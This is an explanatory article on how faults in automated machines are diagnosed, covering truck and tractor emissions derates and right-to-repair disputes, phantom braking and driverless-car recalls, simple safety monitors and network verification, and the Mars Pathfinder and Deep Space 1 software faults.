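Most of the published figures come from organisations that want a particular result. EPA's fact sheet cites a US Small Business Administration estimate that the March 2026 guidance on sensors will save $13.79 billion a year: $6.7 billion for operators of light trucks, $2.7 billion for heavy trucks and $4.39 billion for farm vehicles. Both agencies belong to an administration that was promoting the change. The fact sheet doesn't give the number of breakdowns or the cost of each, so readers can't check the total, which is a forecast of savings rather than a measurement of losses.

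The consumer group U.S. PIRG, which campaigns for repair laws, estimated in 2023 that repair restrictions cost American farmers $3 billion a year in downtime and another $1.2 billion in higher repair bills. It based the downtime figure on a survey of 53 farmers, a very small sample for a national estimate. Farm Policy News' *Deere Must Face FTC Right to Repair Lawsuit, Judge Rules* (2025) quotes a farmer whose fertiliser spreader spent 28 days at a John Deere dealership in 2019. His account doesn't show how much of that time was due to restricted software rather than a full workshop or a missing part.

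Hauliers' costs are better documented, but the available figure covers all repair and maintenance, of which exhaust treatment is only a part. The American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's own research body, collects costs from carriers and put repair and maintenance at about 20 cents a mile in 2023. At that rate, a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would cost about $20,000 a year to maintain.

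Most figures given for car owners' losses actually measure losses to garages. The Auto Care Association, which represents independent repairers and parts suppliers, estimated that independent shops lose $3.1 billion a year in revenue because they can't get repair data. Owners would have paid for most of those repairs anyway, so their loss is the difference in price, plus the second trip and the days without a car.

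None of these organisations has measured how many derates came from bad sensors and how many from real emissions faults. EPA could find out, because in February 2026 it demanded failure data from 14 manufacturers that account for more than 80% of the products used in these systems.

### From penalties to warnings

The 2025 guidance is voluntary. EPA can't legally order manufacturers to change machines already in use, so an owner gets the longer countdown only if the manufacturer writes the software and someone installs it. One truck manufacturer told Transport Topics (*EPA to Curb DEF Shutdowns in New and Existing Trucks*) that it could update trucks from model year 2020 onwards over the air but had no date yet.

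In July 2026 EPA went further and proposed replacing all required derates on new engines with lights and sounds. Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies on such rules, explains that the present schedule could continue through model year 2028. After that, manufacturers could still keep some derates to protect the hardware. The head of the engine makers' association told Congress that running these systems without any fluid could wreck equipment.

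EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) claims savings of up to $12 billion, or $6,000 per new truck. The savings come from shorter emissions warranties and have little to do with derates. Van Ness Feldman notes that EPA concedes higher operating costs would offset much of them. EPA also says the proposal keeps nearly 90% of the NOx reductions expected from the 2023 rule.

The environmental groups reply that EPA never estimated how much NOx would rise without derates. They calculate that if 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without fluid, emissions between 2027 and 2055 would rise by 2.4 to 4.3 million tons, and the increase would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths. If 20% did, the extra emissions would be about ten times as large. These results depend almost entirely on the assumed percentages, and nobody knows how many drivers would ignore a buzzer that sounds for 90 seconds at a time. Still,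 a small share of trucks can do a lot of harm when each one pollutes so much more, and EPA should have made an estimate before it proposed the change.

EPA had not yet finalized the rule on 16 November 2026, when Clark (2026) wrote *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* for fleets still waiting for it. Until EPA finalizes the rule, the schedule that ends at 25 mph remains the law for model year 2027 trucks.

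### The Deere case

Owners of road vehicles in the United States already have considerable rights to repair information. In a letter of 1 July 2026, EPA (2026) reminded manufacturers that they must publish emissions-related service information online, give toolmakers the data they need, and sell their own diagnostic tools to anyone who wants them. The main regulations behind the letter date from 2003 and 2009 and don't require manufacturers to hand over source code. The letter followed a presidential memorandum on the "freedom to fix". Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that the letter and memorandum add little to existing law.

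Tractor owners were in a weaker position. In guidance issued in February 2026, the EPA told owners that they may repair off-road diesels themselves, including by temporarily switching off an emissions control, but it only encouraged manufacturers to supply the tools. So the dispute over tractors went to court, with Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere machines, as the defendant.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere in January 2025, and five states joined the suit. The FTC alleged that Deere gave authorised dealers a complete version of its repair software but gave farmers and independent workshops a lesser one. Deere called the case baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because it doesn't carry them out. Western Ag Network's *Federal Court Rejects Deere's Motion to Dismiss FTC Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* reports that Deere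 also argued that farmers had known about its repair practices when they bought the machines. The judge let the case go ahead in June 2025.

Deere settled on 8 July 2026. Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that the company must make its diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent shops, and that its dealers may not retaliate against people who use them. Deere must also pay the states $1 million for their costs and accept ten years of oversight. The settlement needed the judge's approval, and the FTC's page on the case, *Federal Trade Commission, Plaintiff v. Deere & Company, Defendant*, lists it as pending.

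Farmers had sued Deere separately in 2022. Deere agreed in that case to pay $99 million to people who had paid it or its dealers for repairs to large farm equipment since January 2018, according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere's $99 Million Settlement and the Right to Repair Landscape* (2026). Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (August 2026) reported that final approval was expected some time after the start of 2027.

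Repair campaigners welcomed the FTC settlement, but Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports that some asked why the government had not gone to trial. A trial might have established whether Deere broke the law, and would have made more of the evidence public, but the settlement gets tools to farmers sooner. How useful the tools are will depend on what Deere charges under the order's "fair and reasonable" terms, and on whether the software can do everything the dealer's can, including setting up new parts.

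### State laws, federal bills and the European rules

The settlement binds only Deere. Colorado passed the first state law on farm equipment repair in 2023. It requires manufacturers to supply tools, parts and software to owners and independent repairers, but bars those owners and repairers from using them to defeat safety or emissions controls. Oregon banned parts pairing for many consumer devices in 2024 but left out farm machinery and motor vehicles.

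For cars, Massachusetts passed a repair law in 2012, and carmakers agreed in 2014 to offer similar access nationwide. Voters in Massachusetts in 2020 and in Maine in 2023 extended the right to data that cars send wirelessly. The REPAIR Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in 2025, would do much the same for the whole country. Carmakers say the 2014 agreement is enough, but independent repairers disagree. CollisionWeek's *Trump 'Freedom to Fix' Memorandum Directs EPA to Expand Aftermarket Emissions Repair* (2026) reported that the two sides still held these positions in June 2026.

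The European Union settled more of this by regulation. Its 2018 rules on vehicle approval require carmakers to give independent workshops the same repair information and diagnostic access as their own dealers, for a reasonable fee, and a 2013 regulation does something similar for tractors. Fiat Chrysler let workshops clear codes and calibrate parts only after they had registered, paid and connected to its server. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 that a manufacturer could not add conditions that the 2018 rules don't contain, even for security.

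Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also let users of connected products, including tractors and cars, obtain the data their products generate and share it with a repairer of their choice. This helps with diagnosis, but the Act gives no right to send commands back to the machine. A workshop can therefore learn from the data that a sensor has failed without gaining the right to pair a new one.

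### Tampering, safety and security

Manufacturers' strongest argument concerns emissions. CCJ's *EPA mandate* reports that truck makers often cited the law against tampering as a reason to withhold software, because a tool that can switch off the exhaust treatment for a test can also switch it off permanently. Tampering is common. EPA estimated in 2020 that owners had removed or disabled emissions controls on more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about a decade, and Van Ness Feldman cites the agency's figure of more than a ton of extra NOx per truck.

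But those owners tampered while the makers were still restricting their tools, and mostly with products other companies sold for the purpose. So the restrictions did not prevent tampering, though there might have been more of it without them. A derate that won't clear may even encourage it, since an owner who has lost a week's work to a bad sensor has a reason to get rid of the whole system. Deere itself asked EPA in June 2025 to confirm that temporary overrides for repair were legal, and EPA did so, according to CDLLife's *Feds affirm 'right to repair' non-road diesel equipment for farmers and owners*.

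Enforcing the law against people who tamper would be a more direct remedy than keeping repair tools from everyone, but the US government has been doing less of it. In January 2026, EPA and the Justice Department stopped pursuing tampering as a crime. Wider access to tools, no derates and weak enforcement are each defensible alone, but together they leave little to stop owners from tampering to avoid buying diesel exhaust fluid.

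The security argument against open access is strongest when the access is remote. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over the mobile-phone network, including its brakes at low speed, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. After Massachusetts required open access to wireless vehicle data, NHTSA warned in 2023 that attackers could use such a system to send commands to many cars at once. Two months later it accepted a short-range connection, which works only close to the car, as a safer way to comply. Repairers often point out, rightly, that the Jeep researchers got in through the manufacturer's own connection and not through a repair tool, but adding a second connection could still give attackers another way in.

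There is much less evidence on safety and liability. Manufacturers say that an untrained repairer could leave a heavy machine dangerous and that they might be blamed for the accident. Deere has long said that it supports repairing its machines but not modifying their software. The FTC asked manufacturers for evidence when it studied repair restrictions, and in 2021 it reported that it had found little to support their reasons. The agency later sued Deere, so it is not neutral, but it had first invited the companies to make their case.

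## Cars that brake without an obstacle: control logic that is learned

Unlike a tractor that cuts its own power, which follows a rule its maker could print in the manual, a car that brakes by itself depends partly on rules that nobody wrote. Engineers train a program on labelled pictures of roads until it can pick out vehicles and pedestrians. The program is a neural network, a calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. No single number stands for "shadow" or "lorry", so an engineer can't look up why the program took one for the other.

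Drivers call it phantom braking when such a car slows sharply on a clear road. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, groups it with the automation surprises that airline pilots experience. The car's software interprets the same road differently from the driver, who discovers this only when the car brakes.

### From a picture to the brakes

Carmakers publish little about their detectors, but a simplified system shows the main steps. A camera measures the road ahead, often with a radar, as in the Honda system that CBT News describes. The detector gives each possible object a score between 0 and 1, and the controller ignores any object that scores below a threshold, say 0.95. For the rest, it divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to a collision. If the car is closing at 20 metres a second on an object 30 metres ahead, it has 1.5 seconds, which might be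 short enough for the controller to brake. The controller ignores a bridge's shadow that scores 0.94, but if slightly different light raises the score to 0.96, the car brakes.

Even a very accurate detector will sometimes trigger the brakes when there is no obstacle, because it makes so many decisions. At ten a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If one decision in ten million is a false alarm, the car brakes without cause about once every 278 driving hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would experience this about once in nine months, but a fleet of 695,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, would have about 2,500 false brakings a day.

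Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the car miss more real obstacles. The figures below are invented and assume that a driver meets a real emergency once every 5,000 hours.

| Threshold | False alarms per decision | Driving time between false brakings | False brakings per real emergency | Real obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 180 | 1 in 1,000 |
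| 0.95 | 1 in 10 million | 278 hours | 18 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 million | 2,778 hours | 1.8 | 1 in 20 |

At the middle setting, false brakings outnumber real emergencies by 18 to 1 because emergencies are so rare. The highest setting removes nine-tenths of the false brakings but misses ten times as many obstacles. A designer could instead require several detections in a row, but pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a detector that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle in one picture will often do so again in the next. Waiting also delays braking, and a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres in half a second.

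### Nothing for the workshop to find

After a false braking, the camera still works, the detector has produced a valid score and the brakes have worked as commanded. The car may store no fault code, because the controller cannot independently check whether the road was empty. The crash recorder doesn't help if there was no crash. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11482022* reproduces a Tesla Model Y owner's report of phantom braking at 80 mph with no warning light, followed by a second episode.

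Sometimes the trigger is repeatable. In a complaint copied in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11721817* (2026), the owner of a 2021 Honda Accord named two places in town where the car brakes suddenly at the dark shadow under a bridge. A mechanic could confirm the complaint by driving there on a sunny day, but would have no part to replace, because only the engineers who maintain the software can change how it responds to shadows.

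### Tesla: 695,000 cars and no crashes

In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y for unexpected braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints and estimated that 416,000 cars were involved. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for data, the agency had 758 complaints.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars and lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, or about 25,900 in total without duplicates. Typically the car was travelling at motorway speed and lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane, and many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

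The braking came from the adaptive cruise control and the more advanced functions built on it, not from the emergency braking system, which sounds and displays a warning when it acts. These drivers' cars therefore braked suddenly without any message to explain why.

NHTSA found no crashes and did not identify a definite cause. Some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 that dealt with unexpected deceleration, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably helped, but complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity, as they had with Toyota, and drivers may stop reporting something they are used to. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said it had not concluded that no defect exists.

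### Honda: "normal operation", then a software update

Honda's case, which involves an emergency system called the Collision Mitigation Braking System, is more serious because people reported crashes. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) initially covered about 1.7 million CR-Vs and Accords and 278 complaints. In April 2024 the agency widened the investigation to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which must come before NHTSA can demand a recall (Carrier Management, 2024).

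By then NHTSA had 1,294 complaints. Together with Honda's own records, they covered 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. (Carrier Management gives 2,876 complaints, which seems to be the total from all sources.) Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits. Many owners said that dealers either couldn't reproduce the braking or called it normal. Dealers could honestly say either, since the braking may not recur on a test drive and false alarms are normal for a detector with a threshold, but these answers don't help an owner decide whether the car is safe to drive.

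A separate NHTSA investigation covers the Honda Insight and Passport. *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* listed 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries among about 295,000 vehicles when the agency upgraded the investigation in January 2025.

On 24 July 2026 Honda told its dealers to update the software on 2017–19 CR-Vs and 2018–20 Accords. Honda's *Product Update* (2026) explained that "software programming issues" in the driver-assistance system could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, a second version of the *Product Update* (2026) said instead that the update would "enhance driver experience" by changing when, or how strongly, the car slows down. Both versions listed the same program numbers, so the mechanic would install the same software in the same 18 minutes. But the second wording makes it much harder to connect the update to a symptom that a customer might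 describe.

Owners of the same models had sued Honda in 2018. CarScoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that the jury sided with the company, which had argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily a defective one. That argument is correct, because every detector has some false alarms, but it doesn't establish how many would make a system defective. NHTSA could still decide that, since GearCrushers described its investigation of the CR-V and Accord as ongoing in spring 2026.

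### The Cruise collision: a mistake that the logs preserved

Driverless cars keep far better records. They store sensor data and the software's interpretation of it, and engineers can replay a recording through the program to see what it detected, how it classified each object and which response it selected.

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her at nearly 19 mph and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

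The engineering firm Exponent analysed the logs, and Cruise published Exponent's root-cause report in January 2024 alongside a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent traced the second movement to the software misclassifying the frontal impact as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. The software made this error because it had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian when the car hit her. One camera had her legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a vehicle fault.

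The car pulled over, which is a sensible response to a minor scrape, but no such scrape had happened. The logs showed where the error arose, so Cruise could change that response. In November 2023 it recalled all 950 of its cars and said that with the new software the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

The logs recorded that the detector failed to classify the legs, but not what in the picture made it fail. They also belonged to Cruise, and only people who are allowed to see a log can use it to diagnose a fault. The company's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

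### Waymo: diagnosed in June, repeated in October

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has published unusually specific diagnoses in its recall reports. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo gave two causes. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. These call for different repairs, so the update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made the car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. All the affected cars had the update by 29 June.

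It did not stop the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped motorway trips nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo announced the two new recalls on 20 November. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

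Waymo had no permanent fix for the closed lanes by the end of November, so the remedy was to keep the cars off motorways. The June diagnosis may have been correct but too narrow. An update can teach a detector to recognise the layouts in 13 known incidents, but the detector may still miss a closure where the cones are placed differently.

The other recall concerned cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but didn't stay stopped. Waymo had corrected this in software before it filed the recall. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar problem with school buses, where cars stopped and then set off while the bus was still signalling. In both cases, as in the Cruise collision, the car stopped correctly and then moved again too soon. A police officer in the road can still be surprised by a car with nobody in it, although Wen expects conflicts between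 people and automated systems to disappear once no human shares the controls.

### A simple controller that can take over

Because nobody can inspect a learned controller line by line, some engineers limit what it can do. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) sets out the main idea. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, alongside a backup controller simple enough for engineers to prove correct. A simple monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

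For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the backup only has to brake. The monitor has to allow for the worst that the learned controller could do before the next check, which is to accelerate as hard as possible. If the car is travelling at speed *v*, checks happen every *T* seconds, the greatest acceleration is *a* and the brakes can slow the car at a rate *b*, the monitor switches to the backup when

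gap < *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*

The first two terms are the distance the car could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to stop. At 20 metres a second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car could cover 2 metres and reach 20.2 metres a second. On a dry road, braking at 6 m/s², it would then need 34 metres to stop, so the monitor takes over at 36 metres. On a wet road, with braking of 4 m/s², it takes over at 53 metres.

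The monitor may have no information on whether the road is wet. Suppose the learned controller plans to start braking 45 metres from the obstacle, at 5 m/s² or, if the road can't support that, as hard as it allows.

| Road | Monitor assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | No takeover; the car stops 5 metres short |
| Dry | Wet | **False takeover** at 53 metres |
| Wet | Dry | The car needs 50 metres and hits the obstacle at about 14 mph |
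| Wet | Wet | Takeover at 53 metres; the car stops in time |

A cautious designer assumes a wet road and accepts the false takeovers, which can be frequent. If the car makes ten such approaches an hour and the learned controller brakes this late in one of every hundred, a false takeover occurs every ten hours on a dry day, compared with one phantom braking every 278 hours in the earlier example. The two look the same to the driver behind. The designers of the US Air Force's automatic ground-collision system for the F-16 faced this problem with human pilots, and they put not impeding the pilot ahead of preventing the crash. Their system therefore waits until almost the last moment to pull the aircraft up.

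The proof also assumes that the measured gap is correct. If the monitor and the learned controller use the same detector, a shadow that causes a false detection will affect both, so the monitor needs another source, such as radar. Monitors that judge the quality of their own sensor data can also fail. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers about 2.4 million Teslas, describes the problem as a failure of the driving software's self-check to detect that poor visibility had degraded the software and to warn the driver appropriately.

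### Proofs and explanations

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the network itself, using verification programs that calculate the range of outputs a range of inputs can produce. For example, one unit of a network might compute 2*x* − *y* and replace any negative result with zero. If *x* lies between 1 and 2 and *y* between 0 and 1, the program can establish without a test drive that the output lies between 1 and 4. Over many layers the calculated ranges grow too wide to be useful, so the program splits the inputs into smaller regions and checks each one.

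Verifying neural controllers is getting much faster. In 2025 Haoyu Li, Xiangru Zhong, Bin Hu and Huan Zhang trained neural controllers for several simulated machines and proved that each would return to its target state from anywhere within a calculated region. Their checks ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than an established solver's. But those machines have only a few variables, such as an angle and a speed, while a camera picture has millions. The rule to prove is also hard to write down. "Never brake for a shadow" needs a mathematical definition of a shadow, and engineers trained a detector because nobody could write such definitions.

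Other researchers train the driving model to output reasons for its actions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, described in 2025 and released openly in January 2026, generates a short explanation along with its planned path. On difficult cases, its planning was up to 12% more accurate than that of a version that generated only the path. Its stated reasons did not always match its actions at first, but further training made the two 37% more consistent.

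A stated reason for braking, such as "slowing for debris ahead", would give a mechanic far more information than an empty list of fault codes. The stated reason could still be wrong, but an engineer with a recording can test it by removing the supposed debris from the images and replaying them. If the car still brakes, something else caused the braking.

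## Mars Pathfinder and Deep Space 1: faults diagnosed from Earth

Engineers diagnosing a fault in a spacecraft on Mars have only the data it sends by radio, and their commands take minutes to reach it. With a driverless car, they could inspect the vehicle as well as its logs, and drive it past the same place again. In the late 1990s, two NASA spacecraft, Mars Pathfinder and Deep Space 1, had software faults that testing missed, and engineers on Earth found the cause of each. Deep Space 1 also carried a program that diagnosed faults in its hardware.

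### Resets on Mars

Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997 with a small rover, a camera and a weather station. Its computer soon began resetting itself. Associated Press' *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* reported that the second reset in just over three days had interrupted the transmission of a panorama. A spokeswoman for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, compared the problem to asking a personal computer to do too much at once. Controllers began scheduling activities one after another. This was sensible, but it didn't explain why a busy computer would reset instead of slowing down.

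Reeves (1997), who led the flight software team, later explained the cause in *What really happened on Mars?*. A single processor ran all of the spacecraft's tasks, and the commercial operating system VxWorks always ran the highest-priority task that was able to run. Eight times a second, the computer exchanged data with its instruments. A high-priority distribution task then passed the new data to the tasks that needed them, including a low-priority weather task.

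The distribution task and the weather task shared a lock, a software marker that lets only one task at a time use a piece of data. The weather task normally held the lock very briefly, but the following sequence made it hold on for too long.

| Step | Weather task (low priority) | Other tasks (medium priority) | Distribution task (high priority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the lock | Idle | Idle |
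| 2 | Paused, still holding the lock | Start running | Idle |
| 3 | Paused, still holding the lock | Paused | Wakes to pass on new data |
| 4 | Paused, still holding the lock | Paused | Needs the lock and has to wait |
| 5 | Paused, still holding the lock | Run again | Waiting |
| 6 | Paused, still holding the lock | Paused | Still waiting when the deadline passes; the computer resets |

Engineers call this priority inversion. At step 5 the medium-priority tasks delay a more urgent task, although they don't use the lock. They keep the weather task from running, so it can't release the lock.

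The watchdog in this case was another task, which scheduled the data exchanges and had a higher priority than all three. Every 0.125 seconds, it checked whether the distribution task had finished and reset the computer if it had not. The reset cleared the lock, so the spacecraft recovered, and data already in memory survived. But the reset also cancelled the commands in progress, and the rest of that day's work had to wait until the next day.

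### Eighteen hours with a replica

The flight software contained a trace facility that recorded events such as interrupts and messages between tasks. It wrote them to a ring buffer, a block of memory in which new entries replace the oldest. When the scheduling task found a missed deadline, it stopped the recording, which preserved the events just before the failure. Pathfinder could not send such a large record to Earth, so the trace was useful only in the laboratory.

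JPL's engineers ran the same activities repeatedly on a replica of the spacecraft's computer. According to Reeves in *Priority Inversion*, an article for programmers, they reproduced and diagnosed the reset in less than 18 hours. The tracing was already part of the flight software, so the engineers did not have to modify the program they were testing. Adding instructions to record events can change a program's timing enough to hide a fault that depends on it.

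A more widely circulated account, *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997), summarises a talk by David Wilner of Wind River Systems, the company that made VxWorks. In Wilner's version, the engineers had luckily left the debugging tools in the spacecraft, and they corrected the fault by sending up a short program. Reeves replied that his team had kept the tools deliberately and had used its normal patching process. He also admitted that he had briefed Wilner from memory and had got the problem wrong. Reeves's written account is the better source, since he was responsible for the software. Both men agree that the engineers could not have found the fault without the trace.

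### Changing one setting

Lui Sha, Ragunathan Rajkumar and John Lehoczky had already described the remedy, called priority inheritance, in a 1990 paper. Under priority inheritance, a task that holds a lock takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for the lock until it releases it.

Suppose the weather task needs one more millisecond to release the lock, and the medium-priority tasks have 60 milliseconds of work left. Without priority inheritance, the distribution task waits 61 milliseconds and may miss its deadline. With priority inheritance, the weather task runs first, and the distribution task waits only one millisecond.

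VxWorks included optional priority inheritance, but Wind River had left it off by default for this kind of lock to save processing time. Pathfinder's programmers had turned it on for several other critical locks and missed this one. The setting was a single value in memory, but changing it would affect every lock of the same kind created afterwards. Reeves's team didn't know whether that would slow the computer or change how other parts of the software behaved. Wind River analysed the operating system and expected little effect, provided that only one task waited for any one item, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL then tested the change extensively before sending it.

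The patch contained only the differences between the software on Mars and the corrected version on Earth. Software on the spacecraft checked the patch and applied it. According to Woehr (1999), in *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves*, Pathfinder carried two copies of its control software, and the team never deleted one of the originals, so that it always had a clean version to start from. (McHale (1997), in *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch*, reported that NASA had raised the priority of the task in question. That may be a loose description of priority inheritance, which raises it only while another task is waiting.)

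Keeping two versions of the software also caused an anxious moment before the landing. A member of the team recalls an unexpected message that looked like the behaviour of the old software (NASA, 2013). The engineers had barely ten minutes to send a restart command, which would take eleven minutes to arrive. They could not check which version was running, because the spacecraft was not set up to report its version number and there was no time to ask.

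### Failures that engineers saw once

The reset had occurred during testing before the landing, but the engineers could not reproduce it. Jones reports, from Wilner's talk, that they attributed it to a hardware glitch and decided it probably wasn't important. Reeves says that the engineers neither forgot it nor thought it unimportant, but gave it a lower priority than the landing software and ran out of time. This was a reasonable choice, because the spacecraft could recover from a reset on the Martian surface, while an error during the descent could have ended the mission. Pathfinder operated three times longer than planned, according to NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission*.

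The computer was also busier on Mars than it had been in the laboratory tests. Data came back from Mars faster than the team had expected, so the spacecraft did more scientific work at once. A JPL engineer told McHale that the team had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at the same time.

Engineers can sometimes diagnose a fault without reproducing the failure, as they did with another Pathfinder fault. David Cummings, who built the trace facility, describes it in *Haven’t found that software glitch, Toyota?* (2010). A colleague had written a calculation whose result had to be even, and had added a check in case it wasn't. The check failed once in the laboratory and never again, even over many thousands of repetitions.

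The calculation was correct as written. The only explanation the team could think of was that an interrupt had arrived at exactly the wrong microsecond and the operating system had then lost the record of whether to carry a digit. The engineers read the operating system's code and found that mistake. They could do so because they had the code and because the check had identified which calculation went wrong, which was far more information than a reset alone would have provided.

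Cummings wrote his article while Toyota was telling Congress that its tests had cleared the electronic throttle. He argued that laboratory tests could not justify such confidence. His example supports this argument but is not evidence that Toyota's software contained a similar mistake.

### How Livingstone inferred which part had failed

Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998, tested new technology for later missions. For several days in May 1999, a program called Remote Agent controlled parts of it, including the ion engine and the camera. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three main components. A planner turned goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, into a schedule. An executive carried out the schedule by sending commands. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, used those commands and the spacecraft's readings to work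 out what condition each part was in.

Most controllers diagnose faults with rules that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "if this voltage is too low, store that code". Livingstone instead used a model of the spacecraft. The model listed the possible modes of each type of part, including failures, and what the part would do in each mode. For example, a switch could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. The model used broad categories such as "current" and "no current" instead of exact values.

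After each command, Livingstone predicted the sensor readings. If the actual readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that would produce them. In the simplified example below, the executive has commanded a switch to turn the camera off. One sensor reports the switch's position and another reports whether current is flowing.

| Switch position sensor | Current sensor | What could explain both readings | Likeliest explanation |
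|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No current | Everything works | Everything works |
| On | Current | The switch is stuck on, or both sensors are wrong | Switch stuck on |
| On | No current | The position sensor is wrong, or the switch is stuck on and the current sensor is wrong | Position sensor wrong |
| Off | Current | The current sensor is wrong, or the switch is stuck on and the position sensor is wrong | Current sensor wrong |

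If parts fail independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the probability that two particular parts have both failed is one in a million. Livingstone therefore checked single failures before double ones. When it found a contradiction, such as between "switch off" and "current sensor working", it also skipped every other combination that contained that pair. This saved a great deal of work, because the model of Deep Space 1 had 12 switches with seven modes each, which allows 7<sup>12</sup>, or about 13.8 billion, combinations for the switches alone.

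Livingstone used the same model to suggest a repair. For a switch that seemed stuck, it might propose sending the command again. If repeated attempts failed, it reported the switch as permanently stuck, and the planner made a new schedule with the camera left on.

In another test, the spacecraft appeared to be turning the wrong way. Livingstone inferred that one of a pair of thruster valves was stuck closed. It could not identify which one, but it recommended a way of steering that would work in either case.

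The team simulated these failures by feeding Livingstone false readings. The tests showed that the program could reason correctly on a working spacecraft, but the false readings matched failures already in its model, which made them easier to diagnose than a fault that nobody had modelled would be.

### The deadlock

Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May 1999. By 7 a.m. on Tuesday, it had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped making progress. Engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information, then ended the test. By late afternoon they had found the cause.

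Two tasks in the executive depended on signals from each other. Before going to sleep, a task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived, and it slept only if the counter hadn't changed. On Deep Space 1, one task checked its counter and found nothing new. Before it could go to sleep, the other task sent a signal. The signal could wake only a task that was already asleep, so it had no effect. The first task then went to sleep, while the other waited for a reply. Neither could wake the other, which programmers call a deadlock.

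The fix is to make the check and the sleep a "critical section", so that no other task can run between them. The engineers quickly wrote a patch, but the project's managers decided not to send it, because it needed more testing and the deadlock was unlikely to recur within a few hours. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour test overnight and ran it on Friday with the faulty code still in place. The deadlock did not recur, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives.

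Another problem occurred in Friday's test, when one reading was lost between the flight software and Remote Agent. As a result, Livingstone's estimate of the ion engine's condition was wrong. This did no harm, and the engineers never learned why the reading had disappeared. Bernard and colleagues note that resending each reading at regular intervals would have prevented the problem.

A member of the team told McHale that they had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing the deadlock. But the most realistic replicas were scarce and ran no faster than the spacecraft. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team completed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. Repeating a test also doesn't control when one task interrupts another, so thousands of runs can miss the same brief gap.

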